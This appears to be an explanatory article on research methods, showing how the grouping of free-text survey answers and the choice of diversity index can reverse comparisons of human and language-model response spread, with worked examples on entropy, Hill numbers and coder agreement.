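# Grouping equivalent free-text answers before comparing the spread of human and model responses

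## Why free-text answers are grouped before their spread is compared

An open question has no list of answers to choose from, so respondents answer in their own words. Researchers now put such questions to both people and large language models (programs that write by picking one word or word-piece after another, according to probabilities learned from an enormous body of text), and they often want to know whose answers vary more. They can't tell from the raw text alone, because someone first has to decide which answers say the same thing in different words, and the result depends on that decision.

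In *LLMs Don't Respond Like Humans*, Huang, Sepulvado and Lerner (2025) asked roughly 1,000 members of an American survey panel and several models to say in their own words what AI means to them. One off-the-shelf model gave three smooth sentences about machines that do tasks requiring human intelligence, learn from data, recognize patterns and may transform industries. After further training on 100 human answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo instead produced "hype" and "Robots that can think and learn".

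The same set of answers can make either people or the model look more varied, depending on how the answers are grouped. In an invented example, people write "Robots that think", "Computers that think" and "Hype", while the model writes "Machines that learn from data", "Software that recognizes patterns" and "Systems that make decisions". Compared word for word, each side has three different answers. If answers are grouped by the ability they mention, the first two human answers count as one, so the people have two kinds of answer and the model has three. If they are grouped by whether they describe AI or dismiss it, the people have two kinds and the model has one.

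A pool is all the answers to one question from one source. A group is a set of answers that the researcher treats as the same. A grouping divides a pool into groups that do not overlap, and its granularity is how finely it divides the pool, from exact wording to broad themes. Spread is how widely a pool is distributed over its groups. As the toy example suggests, changing the granularity can reverse which of two pools has the greater spread.

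People make the comparison for two reasons. One is a fear about culture. If many people write with the help of a few models, and those models keep to a narrow range, what people collectively express could narrow too. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) examine one version of this fear, the claim that different models share a "hivemind". They point out that homogeneity is comparative, since a pool of responses can only be narrow relative to another pool.

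The other, practical reason is that some social scientists use models as stand-ins for survey respondents, and stand-ins that all reply alike are of little use. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) makes diversity a central requirement, meaning that simulated answers should vary as the population's do. It cites a game in which each player requests between 11 and 20 points and earns 20 more for requesting exactly one less than the opponent. Models almost always requested 19 or 20, while people's requests varied much more widely, with a median of 17. Such numbers can be compared without grouping, but free text needs it, and most simulation studies avoid free text. Only 11 of the 53 studies reviewed in *Too Open for Opinion?* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2025) had any open-text component.

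*AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024) describes a study by Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero that addresses both concerns. The researchers asked around 800 people on Prolific, a site for recruiting paid survey takers, whether they used language models to answer open-ended survey questions. About a third said they had, most often for help expressing their thoughts. The researchers then compared model-written text with human answers from three studies that predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The model text was more uniform and more positive. The human answers were more concrete and emotional, and they contained more dehumanizing language about Black Americans, Democrats and Republicans.

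How far such differences in tone are also differences in opinion depends on how the answers are grouped. Xu distinguishes two kinds of respondent. Some have a model sharpen a view they already hold, so they lose their own phrasing but their opinion is still counted. Others replace their own view with the model's account of what people think. Grouping answers by wording would show a loss of spread in both cases, while grouping them by opinion would show it only in the second.

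### From two pools of text to a verdict

The procedure has five steps: collect a pool of answers from each source under the same prompt, choose the unit to count, divide the units into groups, compute each pool's spread over those groups, and compare the spreads.

A pool of "human" answers may contain a good deal of model text. In surveys that Xu and Malkin (2026) ran with 250 participants for *A Penny for Your Prompts*, the share of suspected model-assisted answers ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk, an older recruitment site. They could only suspect model use because they had no independent record of it. If models write more uniformly than people, this contamination makes people look less varied than they are. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, removed 12 of their 114 recruits as likely bots, then repeated part of the analysis on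 answers that earlier researchers had gathered in person before models were in common use. Pool size also matters, because a larger pool is more likely to include a rare answer. France and Albinsson (2026), in *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models*, had 173 students describe five American cities, so they collected a similar number of model answers for every combination of settings they tested.

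The unit to be grouped can be a whole answer, a single claim within it, or an argument, meaning a claim together with its reasons. The model's off-the-shelf answer about AI above holds at least four claims, while "hype" holds one. They count equally as whole answers, but splitting them into claims gives the model at least four times as many items to group. Wenger and Kenett used whole answers, joining everything a participant wrote for one prompt into a single string. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) breaks each response into claims, groups claims with the same meaning and measures the spread of the groups. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) describes an experiment that asked for arguments: models had to name a possible use of language models and explain it. The researchers merged similar responses before counting, because models may name nearly identical uses but give different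 reasons. A researcher studying the reasons would have kept those answers separate.

Either people or software can group the answers. Survey researchers call it coding when people read the answers and assign them to categories, usually with a codebook, which is a written list of the categories and the rules for using them. Other researchers use software that groups answers using embeddings or entailment. Either way, the human and model answers must be sorted into the same set of categories. If the human answers go into twelve categories and the model answers into five broader ones, their spreads can't be compared directly.

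### Embeddings and entailment

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. The embedding model in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* assigns 1,536 numbers to each response. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two such lists point in the same direction:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products and divides the sum by the product of the lists' lengths as vectors. The result is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. For the lists (1, 0) and (1, 1), it is about 0.71. A researcher can group two answers when their similarity passes a threshold, or skip grouping and measure the distance, 1 minus the cosine, between every pair of answers in a pool, as Wenger and Kenett do.

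Comparing answers without grouping them still requires a judgment about which answers are similar, and the embedding model makes that judgment implicitly. *emb-diversity* (2026) compared about 800 human and 800 model-written essays on the same topics. With an embedding built to capture meaning, the average distance between two essays was almost identical, at 0.825 for people and 0.824 for models. With an embedding built to capture style, it was 0.348 for people and 0.089 for models. (The two embeddings have different scales, so distances are comparable only within the same embedding.) Both results can be right, because people and models covered a similar range of ideas but the models wrote in a much more uniform style.

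One text entails another if the truth of the first would make the second true. "AI will take truck drivers' jobs" entails "AI will take some jobs", but the reverse does not hold, so the two are not equivalent. Researchers often treat two texts as having the same meaning if each entails the other. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) says that semantic entropy, a 2023 measure of how much a model's answers vary in meaning, uses this two-way test. The paper instead uses a language model to judge whether two answers are similar, so researchers can define similarity for each task.

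### Measures of spread

Once the answers are grouped, their spread can be calculated. For a pool of N answers in K groups, let pᵢ be the share of answers in group i. For example, suppose ten people's answers to the AI question fall into groups of 5, 3, 1 and 1, while ten answers from a model fall into groups of 4, 3 and 3.

| Measure | Formula | People (5, 3, 1, 1) | Model (4, 3, 3) | More varied side |
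|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | K | 4 | 3 | People |
| Shannon entropy | H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ | 1.17 | 1.09 | People |
| Effective number of groups | exp(H) | 3.22 | 2.97 | People |
| Top share | largest pᵢ | 0.50 | 0.40 | Model |
| Simpson index | Σ pᵢ² | 0.36 | 0.34 | Model |
| Unique rate | answers alone in their group ÷ N | 0.20 | 0 | People |

Shannon entropy measures the uncertainty about which group a randomly picked answer belongs to. It is zero when every answer is in one group and reaches its maximum, ln K, when all K groups are equally common. For the people's answers here, it is 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.23 + 0.23 = 1.17. Few readers have an intuition for an entropy of 1.17, so many papers convert it to the effective number of groups, which is the number of equally common groups that would give the same entropy. For the people's four uneven groups, this number is about 3.2.

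The Simpson index is the chance that two answers picked at random share a group, so a high value means low spread. The formula in the table assumes that the first answer goes back into the pool before the second is drawn. If it doesn't go back, the chances are 26/90 for the people and 24/90 for the model, or about 0.29 and 0.27, so the people's value is still higher.

The two sides of the table conflict even though the grouping is unchanged. The number of groups and the unique rate respond strongly to rare answers, of which the people have two, while the top share and the Simpson index respond mostly to the biggest groups. A single figure can therefore mislead. Schaeffer and colleagues read the effective number together with the top share because an effective number near 2 may come from two groups of equal size or from one dominant group and many rare answers. If 87 of 100 answers agree and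 the other 13 are each unique, the effective number is about 2.05, close to the 2 that two groups of 50 give.

The unique rate depends on whether it is calculated over distinct answers or all answers. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) reports on a task in which people name words that begin with a given letter. Participants produced 1,790 words, of which 476 were distinct, and 201 of the distinct words were each given by only one participant. Those 201 words are 42% of the distinct words but about 11% of all the words produced. The choice of denominator does not change the result for the models in that study, since none came near the human level of variability, but unique rates from different papers can't be compared directly if their denominators differ.

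Spread can be calculated the same way for closed questions, with less to dispute because the questionnaire fixes the groups in advance. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) reports an effective number of 4.94 for Americans who rated emotions on a six-point scale, compared with an average of 2.79 for models. Anyone who doubts that gap can dispute the sample or the prompt, but if the answers had been free text, they could also dispute how the answers were grouped.

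### Three things called model spread

A human pool usually has one answer from each of many people. A researcher can build a model pool by asking one model the same question repeatedly, asking several models, or asking one model under different personas (short descriptions of the person it should answer as).

Asking one model the same question many times is the cheapest method and the least like a survey. Abdurahman, Atari and colleagues (2024), in *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research*, liken it to questioning the same participant repeatedly, with the variation showing how sure the model is of its answer. They gave GPT-3.5, a model long since superseded, a moral questionnaire 1,000 times and found a variance 43 to 121 times smaller than among people. Brousse and Radpour (2026) found a similar pattern in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across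 humans and language models*. They had 108 people and the model Llama 3.3 70B rate, from 1 to 5, the ability of a person in sentences with "even" or "only". The model rated each sentence 20 times in each layout of the scale and gave every "only" sentence a 5 every time, while people averaged 4.31. Raising the temperature, which makes unlikely words more likely, changed very little on a subset of the sentences.

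That example covers one model and a rating scale, where repeated answers are easy to see. In free text, a model can give the same judgment in twenty different wordings, and readers can see the repetition only after equivalent answers are grouped.

*CogGym* (2026) also finds that repeated runs are markedly less diverse than human responses. It then asks the model to predict the distribution of people's answers. In the vast majority of experiments, Gemini 3.1 Pro's prediction was closer to the human distribution than its answers from ten separate runs were. Because the prediction is about people, it should not be used to measure how much the model's own answers vary.

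Survey answers vary partly because respondents differ and partly because of chance in how each person answers that day. Repeated runs of one model can represent only the chance variation, so a fairer comparison uses a pool of personas matched to the respondents, with one answer from each. Whether the personas reproduce the differences between people still needs to be tested. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) questions the usual assumption that a model with a persona behaves like a random draw from the people who fit the description.

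A set of different models is a rougher match for a group of people. Wenger and Kenett compared 22 models with 102 people on standard creativity tasks. Because models from one developer tend to resemble each other, they used only seven models in their statistical tests, one per family. Those models' answers were more alike than the people's, but seven is a small population, and it wasn't chosen to represent any group of people.

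Repeated samples from one model do suit the fear that models will make culture less varied. If a million people ask the same model for an idea, they get a million samples from that model, so it makes sense to compare those samples with the ideas a million people would have had on their own. Schaeffer and colleagues drew 50 answers from each of 15 models and report diversity within a model, between models and in the combined pool separately, so readers can choose the figure that fits their question.

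## How finer or coarser groups can reverse a comparison

Even after a researcher has chosen two pools and a measure of spread, the choice of granularity can affect the result. One equation describes this effect by relating a pool's entropy under a fine grouping to its entropy under a coarser one. It holds whenever the two groupings are nested, meaning that every fine group lies wholly inside one coarse group. Exact wordings nest inside ideas, and ideas nest inside themes.

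### The grouping rule for entropy

Let w be the share of a pool that falls in one coarse group, and let r be the share of that coarse group's answers that falls in one of its fine groups. The fine group then holds w × r of the whole pool. If a third of all answers concern sport and half of those concern swimming, swimming has a sixth of the pool. Entropy is the average of −ln(share) over all the answers, where each answer takes the share of its own group. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so for every answer

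−ln(w × r) = −ln w − ln r

Now average each term over the pool. The left side gives the entropy of the fine groups. The first term on the right gives the entropy of the coarse groups. The last term, averaged inside a single coarse group, is the entropy of the fine groups within it, and each coarse group counts in proportion to its share of the pool. Therefore

H(fine) = H(coarse) + Σ w_g H_g

where w_g is the share of coarse group g and H_g is the entropy inside it.

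Leinster's *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), a book on the mathematics of diversity measures, calls this the chain rule and mentions "grouping rule" as a name for a simple case of it. In one of the book's examples, the uncertainty about the next symbol in a French text, with a, à and â as separate symbols, equals the uncertainty about the next letter plus the average uncertainty that remains about its accent. A letter that never takes an accent adds nothing to the second part. *A Characterization of Entropy in Terms of Information Loss* (Baez, Fritz and Leinster, 2011) traces the rule to Shannon and to Faddeev, who proved that Shannon entropy is, up to a constant multiple, the only continuous measure that obeys it.

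When a researcher merges fine groups into coarse ones, the pool's entropy falls by exactly the second term. That term is never negative, so merging never raises entropy. But the same merger can lower the entropy of two pools by very different amounts, which can reverse their ranking.

For effective numbers, the sum becomes a product. The effective number of fine groups equals the effective number of coarse groups multiplied by a weighted geometric mean of the effective numbers within the coarse groups. Leinster gives an example with two equally common genera, one containing 45 equally common species and the other 5. The effective number of species is 2 × √45 × √5 = 30, well below the 50 species present, because half the animals belong to only five species. Answers split the same way, into two themes with 45 and 5 ideas, would also have an effective number of 30.

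Effective numbers also reflect the size of a fall in diversity better than entropy does. In an example that Leinster adapts from the ecologist Lou Jost, a plague wipes out 90% of a million equally common species. Entropy drops by only 17%, while the effective number drops by 90%.

### The condition for a reversal

Write B for a pool's entropy between coarse groups and W for its average entropy within them. The people's lead over the model under the fine grouping is then

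H_people(fine) − H_model(fine) = (B_people − B_model) + (W_people − W_model)

The first bracket is the people's lead under the coarse grouping. The finer grouping reverses the ranking exactly when the second bracket has the opposite sign and is larger in magnitude. If the second bracket has the opposite sign but is smaller in magnitude, the finer grouping only narrows the gap. If one pool has more entropy both between and within the coarse groups, the brackets have the same sign, and that pool leads under both groupings.

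In an invented example, twelve people say what they would do with a spare hour. Four would sleep, three would read, two would watch TV, two would play games and one would take a bath, and those who choose the same activity word it identically. A model answers the question twelve times, wording each answer differently, but eight of its answers mean "learn a language" and four mean "call family". The coarsest grouping has three themes: leisure at home, self-improvement and family. All the people's answers go under leisure at home.

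| Grouping | People's groups | Model's groups | Effective number, people | Effective number, model | More varied side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | 4, 3, 2, 2, 1 | twelve groups of 1 | 4.56 | 12 | Model |
| Idea | 4, 3, 2, 2, 1 | 8, 4 | 4.56 | 1.89 | People |
| Theme | 12 | 8, 4 | 1 | 1.89 | Model |

The model leads by wording, the people lead by idea, and the model leads again by theme. The entropies behind these figures confirm that each step obeys the rule:

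| Coarse and fine level | Between, people | Between, model | Within, people | Within, model | Total, people | Total, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas, then wordings | 1.517 | 0.637 | 0 | 1.848 | 1.517 | 2.485 |
| Themes, then ideas | 0 | 0.637 | 1.517 | 0 | 1.517 | 0.637 |
| Themes, then wordings | 0 | 0.637 | 1.517 | 1.848 | 1.517 | 2.485 |

In the first row, the people have no entropy within ideas, because each idea has a single wording. The model's eight language answers have entropy ln 8 = 2.079 and its four family answers have ln 4 = 1.386, which average 1.848 when weighted by two thirds and one third. The people's entropy is 0.881 higher than the model's between ideas but 1.848 lower within them, so it is 0.968 lower by wording (the last digits differ slightly because of rounding). In the second row, the people's entropy is 0.637 lower between themes but 1.517 higher within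 them, so it is 0.881 higher by idea.

In the last row, the model has more entropy both between themes and within them, so it leads at both the coarsest and finest levels, as the condition requires. But at the idea level, which lies between the two, the people have more than twice as many effective groups as the model. A researcher who tried only the finest and coarsest groupings would wrongly conclude that granularity made no difference.

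The model's score of 12 by exact wording is the highest that twelve answers can reach, so it depends on the number of samples as well as on the model. If the twelve people had also phrased their answers in twelve different ways, both sides would have scored 12. Long free-text answers rarely repeat word for word, and when none repeat, grouping by exact wording is useless for telling pools apart. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) sorts ten sampled solutions by meaning before computing their entropy, so that paraphrases don't count as variety.

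The placement of group boundaries matters as well as the number of groups. Suppose the researcher keeps three themes but counts reading as self-improvement and widens the family theme to "time with others", which includes playing games. The people now have groups of 7, 3 and 2, with an effective number of 2.61. The model still has groups of 8 and 4, with an effective number of 1.89, so the people's answers are now more spread out. If only reading had moved, the people's effective number would have risen to 1.75 and the model's would still have been higher. Both sets of themes are reasonable, and a report that gave only the number of themes would not show which set was used.

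Some groupings cut across each other, as a grouping by topic and one by tone do. Neither is coarser than the other, so the rule does not link them directly, but switching between them can still reverse a comparison. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) measured the entropy of news text over syntactic constructions and over lexical types, which are grammatical classes of words such as count nouns and proper nouns. Human text had the highest entropy over syntactic constructions, at 3.342, compared with 3.221 to 3.284 for the models. Over lexical types, human text had an entropy of 4.727, and only one model, Falcon, had a lower value, at 4.700. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) likewise reports that human news writing was the most diverse in syntax, while text from 2023 models was the most diverse in lexical types. Comparisons of product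 ideas face a similar problem when one study sorts ideas into categories and another measures the distance between embeddings.

### How the choice of index can also change the ranking

Two researchers can agree on every group and still disagree about which pool of answers is more varied, as in the earlier example with ten answers about AI in each pool.

The number of groups, the effective number, the Simpson index and the top share can all be derived from one family of measures, which the ecologist Mark Hill introduced in 1973. The Hill number of order q is

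D_q = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

with the sum running over the groups that contain at least one answer. The formula has no value at q = 1, where it would divide by zero, but as q approaches 1 the result approaches exp(H), the effective number of groups that this article has used so far. Every Hill number is an effective number in the wider sense that K equally common groups give the value K at every order.

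| Order q | Hill number | People (5, 3, 1, 1) | Model (4, 3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | number of groups | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | exponential of entropy | 3.22 | 2.97 |
| 2 | 1 ÷ Simpson index | 2.78 | 2.94 |
| Infinity | 1 ÷ top share | 2 | 2.5 |

The order determines how much rare groups count. At order 0, each group adds 1 to the sum, however small it is. At order 2, a group with half the answers adds 0.25 and a group with a tenth of them adds 0.01. In the AI example, the people's answers have the greater spread up to an order of about 1.5, above which the model's do.

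*Robust estimation of microbial diversity in theory and in practice* (2013) works out how the Hill numbers change as rare species multiply. For an invented case with answers instead of microbes, suppose 90% of a pool gives one answer and the remaining 10% is spread evenly over other answers. If the number of those rare answers grows from 10 to 100, the number of groups rises from 11 to 101. The effective number at order 1 rises from 1.74 to 2.19, and at order 2 it hardly moves, from 1.233 to 1.234. So a researcher who splits rare answers more finely can change the count enormously without changing the Simpson index in any way that a reader would notice. (A small sample also gives a poor estimate of how many rare answers exist, which makes counts the least stable of these measures.)

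The effect of granularity therefore depends on the index. Leinster proves a version of the chain rule for each order, which implies that merging groups never raises any Hill number of order 0 or above. The order q determines how strongly the variety inside each coarse group counts. A coarse group's weight is proportional to its share raised to the power q, and the type of average also changes with q. For two themes with 80% and 20% of the answers, the smaller theme has a weight of 50% at order 0, 20% at order 1 and about 6% at order 2. Finer distinctions inside the small theme could reverse a ranking by number of groups without changing the ranking by Simpson index.

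In the spare-hour example, both reversals occur whichever order of Hill number the researcher picks, so the grouping alone produces them. When answers are grouped by idea, the people's Hill numbers fall from 5 at order 0 to 3 at order infinity, and the model's fall from 2 to 1.5. At every order, the model's Hill number is 12 when answers are grouped by wording, and the people's is 1 when they are grouped by theme.

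The choice of index affects comparisons in real data often enough to be a concern. Leinster examines published figures for marine organisms at 16 sites on the Norwegian continental shelf. In at least 53 of the 120 pairs of sites, which site is more diverse depends on the order of the index. In the news-text comparison above, by contrast, Shannon entropy and the Gini–Simpson index (1 minus the Simpson index) ranked the sources identically, and the results differed only between constructions and lexical types.

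With so many indices available, a researcher may choose the one that favours the expected result, perhaps without realizing it. Leinster recommends plotting the Hill number against its order, which gives a curve called a diversity profile. His example is the great apes, which include eight species, although 99.99% of the individuals are human. The curve starts at 8 and falls almost at once to just above 1. Neither number alone describes the apes well, but the curve shows that seven of the species are extremely rare. If one pool's curve lies above the other's at every order, the choice among Hill numbers cannot change the ranking under that grouping, but a different grouping might.

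A researcher who must report a single number has some reason to choose order 1. According to *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019), it is the only Hill number that favours neither rare nor common types. *What and Whose Knowledge?* uses it to compare the claims that models make, partly because it balances frequent and rare claims and partly because a model with twice the value is effectively twice as diverse. Other measures suit some purposes better. The top share is more relevant if the concern is that most users will receive the same answer. Low orders are more relevant if the concern is the loss of unusual ideas, although they are difficult to estimate.

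### City descriptions from students and models

The consumer study by France and Albinsson shows how these choices affect a comparison of people with models. Their student respondents described Las Vegas, Los Angeles, Nashville, New Orleans and New York in three tasks. In a word-association task, they gave up to four impressions of each city. In two sentence-completion tasks, a speaker had heard that they had a great time in the city, or a terrible one, and they completed a reply beginning "Yes, I". Market researchers use such tasks, called projective techniques, to bring out associations that direct questions might miss.

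The researchers gave the tasks to six models, including ChatGPT 5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, at five temperatures and with five prompts. For the comparison with people, they kept two settings for each model, which gave twelve model conditions per task. One setting used a basic prompt at temperature 1.0. The other used temperature 1.8 and a prompt that asked for creativity and for answers sampled from the full range of possible responses.

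They counted words instead of whole answers and reduced each word to its stem, so that "fly" and "flying" fell into one group. They calculated the Simpson index and the entropy of the stems, and divided the entropy by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. On this normalized entropy, people ranked first in both sentence tasks and second in word association, behind Gemini with the longer prompt and higher temperature. On the Simpson index, people were about average in all three tasks.

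France and Albinsson suggest that the students used a broad and fairly even vocabulary while sharing some common associations with each city. That would explain why the two indices disagree, but part of the disagreement may come from the normalization. Dividing by the logarithm of the vocabulary size removes the advantage of having more words, so the result measures only how evenly a pool uses its words. In the AI example, the people have higher entropy than the model, but they score 0.84 after division by ln 4, while the model scores 0.99 after division by ln 3. Normalization alone reverses the ranking here, since the groups and the basic index stay the same.

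Merging can even raise normalized entropy. Joining the people's two single answers into one group lowers their entropy from 1.17 to 1.03, as the grouping rule requires, but raises their normalized entropy from 0.84 to 0.94. The students' answers were the shortest or nearly the shortest in every task, so their vocabulary may well have been smaller than the wordier models'. Their first place in the sentence tasks therefore shows that they used their words evenly, but not that they had the largest effective number of words. The comparison is also descriptive, with one aggregate value for each condition and no test of whether the differences exceed chance.

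The models' rankings against each other also depended on the index. Across all the settings, ChatGPT 5.1 and Mistral Medium 3.1 had lower shares of distinct words and of words that appeared only once than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but higher entropy (this time not normalized) and a lower Simpson index. Length probably explains some of this, because their answers were on average about 27 and 20 words longer than Gemini's, and the share of distinct words tends to fall as a text grows and common words recur.

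Counting distinct words can also overstate how varied the content is. For word association, France and Albinsson examined Gemini under the settings that had come closest to the students' diversity scores. Much of its variety seemed to come from compound adjectives such as "walletemptying" and "gumboscented" rather than from a wider range of topics. The software had removed punctuation, so it had probably joined hyphenated words into single new ones. If it had split them at the hyphen instead, "gumbo-scented" would have added to the count for "gumbo", and Gemini's vocabulary would have looked more repetitive. How the software treats hyphens is therefore also a grouping decision.

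The researchers then used a topic model, a statistical method that infers themes from words that often occur together. The themes overlapped heavily. Both sets of answers mentioned crowds, expense and nightlife, but casinos were more prominent in the students' answers, while hot chicken and bachelorette parties were more prominent in Gemini's. The analysis cannot rank the two sets by number of themes, because the researchers chose nine for each, in Gemini's case partly to match the students. To compare spread at this level, they would have to sort both sets into a shared list of themes and count the answers under each.

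## Grouping by human coders and codebooks

Survey researchers build a shared list of themes by coding. They read a sample of the answers, draft categories, write a rule and some examples for each category, and have two people label the same answers independently. They then measure how often the coders agree, settle the disagreements and code the remaining answers. If the coders disagree too often, the researchers usually rewrite the rules and restart the labelling.

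Hudde and Taflinger (2026), in *A Golden Era for Open-Ended Questions?*, report a survey in which 1,419 Americans aged 20 to 33 explained why they would or wouldn't date a supporter of the other party. The two researchers coded answers separately, compared the results, and changed the scheme as new patterns appeared. They repeated this until they agreed on both the categories and how to code the answers. They ended with 15 codes under four broad categories: willing, unwilling, dependent on the situation, and other.

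Many rules in such a codebook settle borderline cases. Here, an answer counts as unwilling only if it mentions no condition under which the person would go on the date, so an answer that begins "I would, as long as" counts as situational. Unwilling answers have separate codes for negative stereotypes and differences in values. The researchers coded "They don't believe in healthcare, gun control" as a difference in values, although another reader might consider it a negative stereotype.

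For Xu and Malkin's surveys of Americans about drones and privacy, two researchers each read the answers and drafted a codebook alone. They then combined the drafts, and each recoded every answer. Their agreement was 0.65 on the Kupper-Hafner coefficient, a measure for answers that can take several codes at once. They reached 100% agreement after discussing the conflicts, but a third coder might still code the answers differently.

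### What agreement between coders measures

Two coders who label at random will still agree on some answers, especially if one category is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of answers on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each assigned categories at random but used each category as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

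Suppose two coders sort 100 answers about the meaning of AI into three categories.

| | B: tool | B: thinking machine | B: hype | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: tool | 30 | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| A: thinking machine | 10 | 28 | 2 | 40 |
| A: hype | 0 | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total for B | 40 | 40 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 30 + 28 + 18 = 76 answers, so p_o is 0.76. Chance would give 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.36. Kappa is therefore 0.40 / 0.64, or about 0.63. Real coders get similar scores on opinions. In the dating study, two student assistants working from the finished codebook scored 0.65 and 0.66 against the researchers' coding, and 0.60 against each other.

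Most of the disagreement in the table is between the categories "tools" and "thinking machines". A researcher can merge them to raise agreement to 96 answers and kappa to 0.88, but this also cuts the effective number of groups from 2.87 to 1.65. A revision that makes the coding more reliable can therefore change the comparison between people and the model. If the model's answers varied mainly between tools and thinking machines, while people's varied between those two and hype, the merger would remove most of the model's variety but leave much of the people's.

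Kappa doesn't measure whether the categories are at the right level. In the earlier spare-hour example, two coders could agree on every answer when sorting by idea, and again when sorting by theme. Kappa would be 1 both times, even though the human answers are more spread out than the model's when grouped by idea and less spread out when grouped by theme.

A single kappa for all the answers can also hide a difference in how consistently coders label human and model answers. A fluent three-sentence answer may be easier to label than a misspelled fragment, or harder because it touches on more things, so it helps to calculate kappa separately for the human and model pools.

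### How a codebook sets the granularity

The number of categories has the most visible effect on measured spread. For the same respondents and answers, the percentages that Hudde and Taflinger publish give an effective number of about 3.7 with their four broad categories and about 11 with their 15 codes.

Broad categories can also merge largely unrelated opinions, which Ma and colleagues call aggregation bias. They imagine a survey on climate change in which one respondent worries that their children won't have clean air and another worries about losing a job in the coal industry. A codebook that records only how worried people are could put both in the same category.

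In the dating study, the "other" category holds 20.1% of the answers, including "don't know", unclear text, refusals such as "N/a" and nonsense. Without it, the effective number of broad categories falls from about 3.7 to 2.8. A model given the same question would probably not type random letters very often, so counting "other" as an ordinary group makes human answers look more varied partly because some people didn't answer.

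Researchers also use "other" for rare but sensible answers, which biases the comparison in the opposite direction. Suppose ten of twenty people say AI is useful and the other ten each give a different answer. The model's twenty answers fall into three listed categories of ten, six and four. If all ten unusual human answers go into "other", the effective number is 2 for the people and 2.8 for the model. If each unusual answer gets its own group, the people's effective number rises to 6.3 and the model's stays at 2.8.

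A less visible choice is whose answers the researcher reads while drafting the categories. Suppose twelve people describe AI: four mention robots, three call it hype, three mention lost jobs, and two define it by what it does (one says it learns, the other that it makes decisions). Of a model's twelve definitions, five are about learning from data, four about recognizing patterns, and three about making decisions.

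| Answers used to draft the codebook | Categories | People's groups | Model's groups | Effective number, people | Effective number, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's | robots, hype, jobs, definitions | 4, 3, 3, 2 | 12 | 3.89 | 1 |
| Model's | learning, patterns, decisions, other | 10, 1, 1 | 5, 4, 3 | 1.76 | 2.94 |
| Both | robots, hype, jobs, learning, patterns, decisions | 4, 3, 3, 1, 1 | 5, 4, 3 | 4.36 | 2.94 |

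The first two codebooks have four categories each, and coders could apply either with perfect agreement. But each codebook makes fine distinctions only among the answers it was drafted from and lumps the others together. Drafting from a mixture of answers reduces this problem, although someone still has to judge whether "robots" and "recognizing patterns" are equally fine categories. The problem can arise in practice because many survey codebooks were drafted from human answers alone, before the comparison with models.

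### The most important problem facing the country

Public opinion researchers met this difficulty long before language models. For decades, pollsters have asked people to name the most important problem facing their country, and scholars have used the answers to measure how diverse the public's concerns are. In *Issue entropy in the Internet age*, Gehrau and Haake (2016) warn that the number of issues and the share of the largest issue both depend heavily on how many categories the researcher uses. Results are therefore comparable only if they use the same categories.

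In Gehrau and Haake's own data, the trend in spread depended on how narrow the categories were. The German polling institute Forsa interviewed 500 people by telephone every working day from 1994 to 2005, about 1.4 million interviews in all, and asked each person for the three most important problems in Germany. Gehrau and Haake sorted the answers into 14 broad categories, which they divided into 95 narrow ones. They rescaled entropy so that 0 meant that a single issue dominated and 1 meant an even spread over all the categories. Over the twelve years, entropy was nearly flat under the broad categories but rose slightly under the narrow ones. Most likely, concerns spread out within the broad issues while the balance between those issues hardly changed.

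The number of categories also affected a comparison between two age groups. Gehrau and Haake counted the issues that at least 10% of respondents named in a given week, following McCombs and Zhu's 1995 study of American polls. With 14 categories, respondents under 20 had about one more such issue than those aged 60 and over, in every year except 2002. With 95 categories, the older group had more. The invented examples produce the same kind of reversal, but this one came from real answers and a codebook that researchers had made for another purpose.

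(The broad scheme also gave slightly higher entropy than the narrow one, which is possible only because of the rescaling.)

This literature distinguishes the number of issues each person names, which Gehrau and Haake call nominal diversity, from how widely answers are distributed across the whole population. Comparisons of people and models often conflate the two. If everyone in a country names the same five problems, nominal diversity is high but there is little disagreement about which problems matter.

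Even the number of answers counted for one person depends on the categories. Peter and de Vreese (2003), in *Agenda‐Rich, Agenda‐Poor*, compared nominal diversity, the number of problems a person names, with thematic diversity, which counts only problems on different themes, in Denmark, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Nominal diversity was higher in every country. A gap is inevitable once anyone names two problems from one theme, and broader themes widen it.

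### Answers that hold several ideas

Each answer should belong to only one group, but a single answer may contain several ideas, such as three opinions or several metaphors for time. A researcher can keep only the main idea or the first one, count every idea as a separate item, or treat each combination of ideas as its own group. If every idea is counted, giving each idea in a four-idea answer a quarter of the weight keeps long answers from dominating the pool. Hudde and Taflinger allowed several codes for one answer only if the codes belonged to the same broad category, so each answer still fell into one broad category. Only 5.7% of the answers needed more than one code.

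In an invented example, five people and a model answer a question about how companies should handle personal data. The five possible themes are deletion, encryption, consent, limits on use and openness. Each person names one theme, and no two people name the same one. The model gives five answers, each naming four themes and leaving out a different one. Four of its answers mention encryption first, and the one that leaves out encryption starts with deletion.

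| Quantity | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
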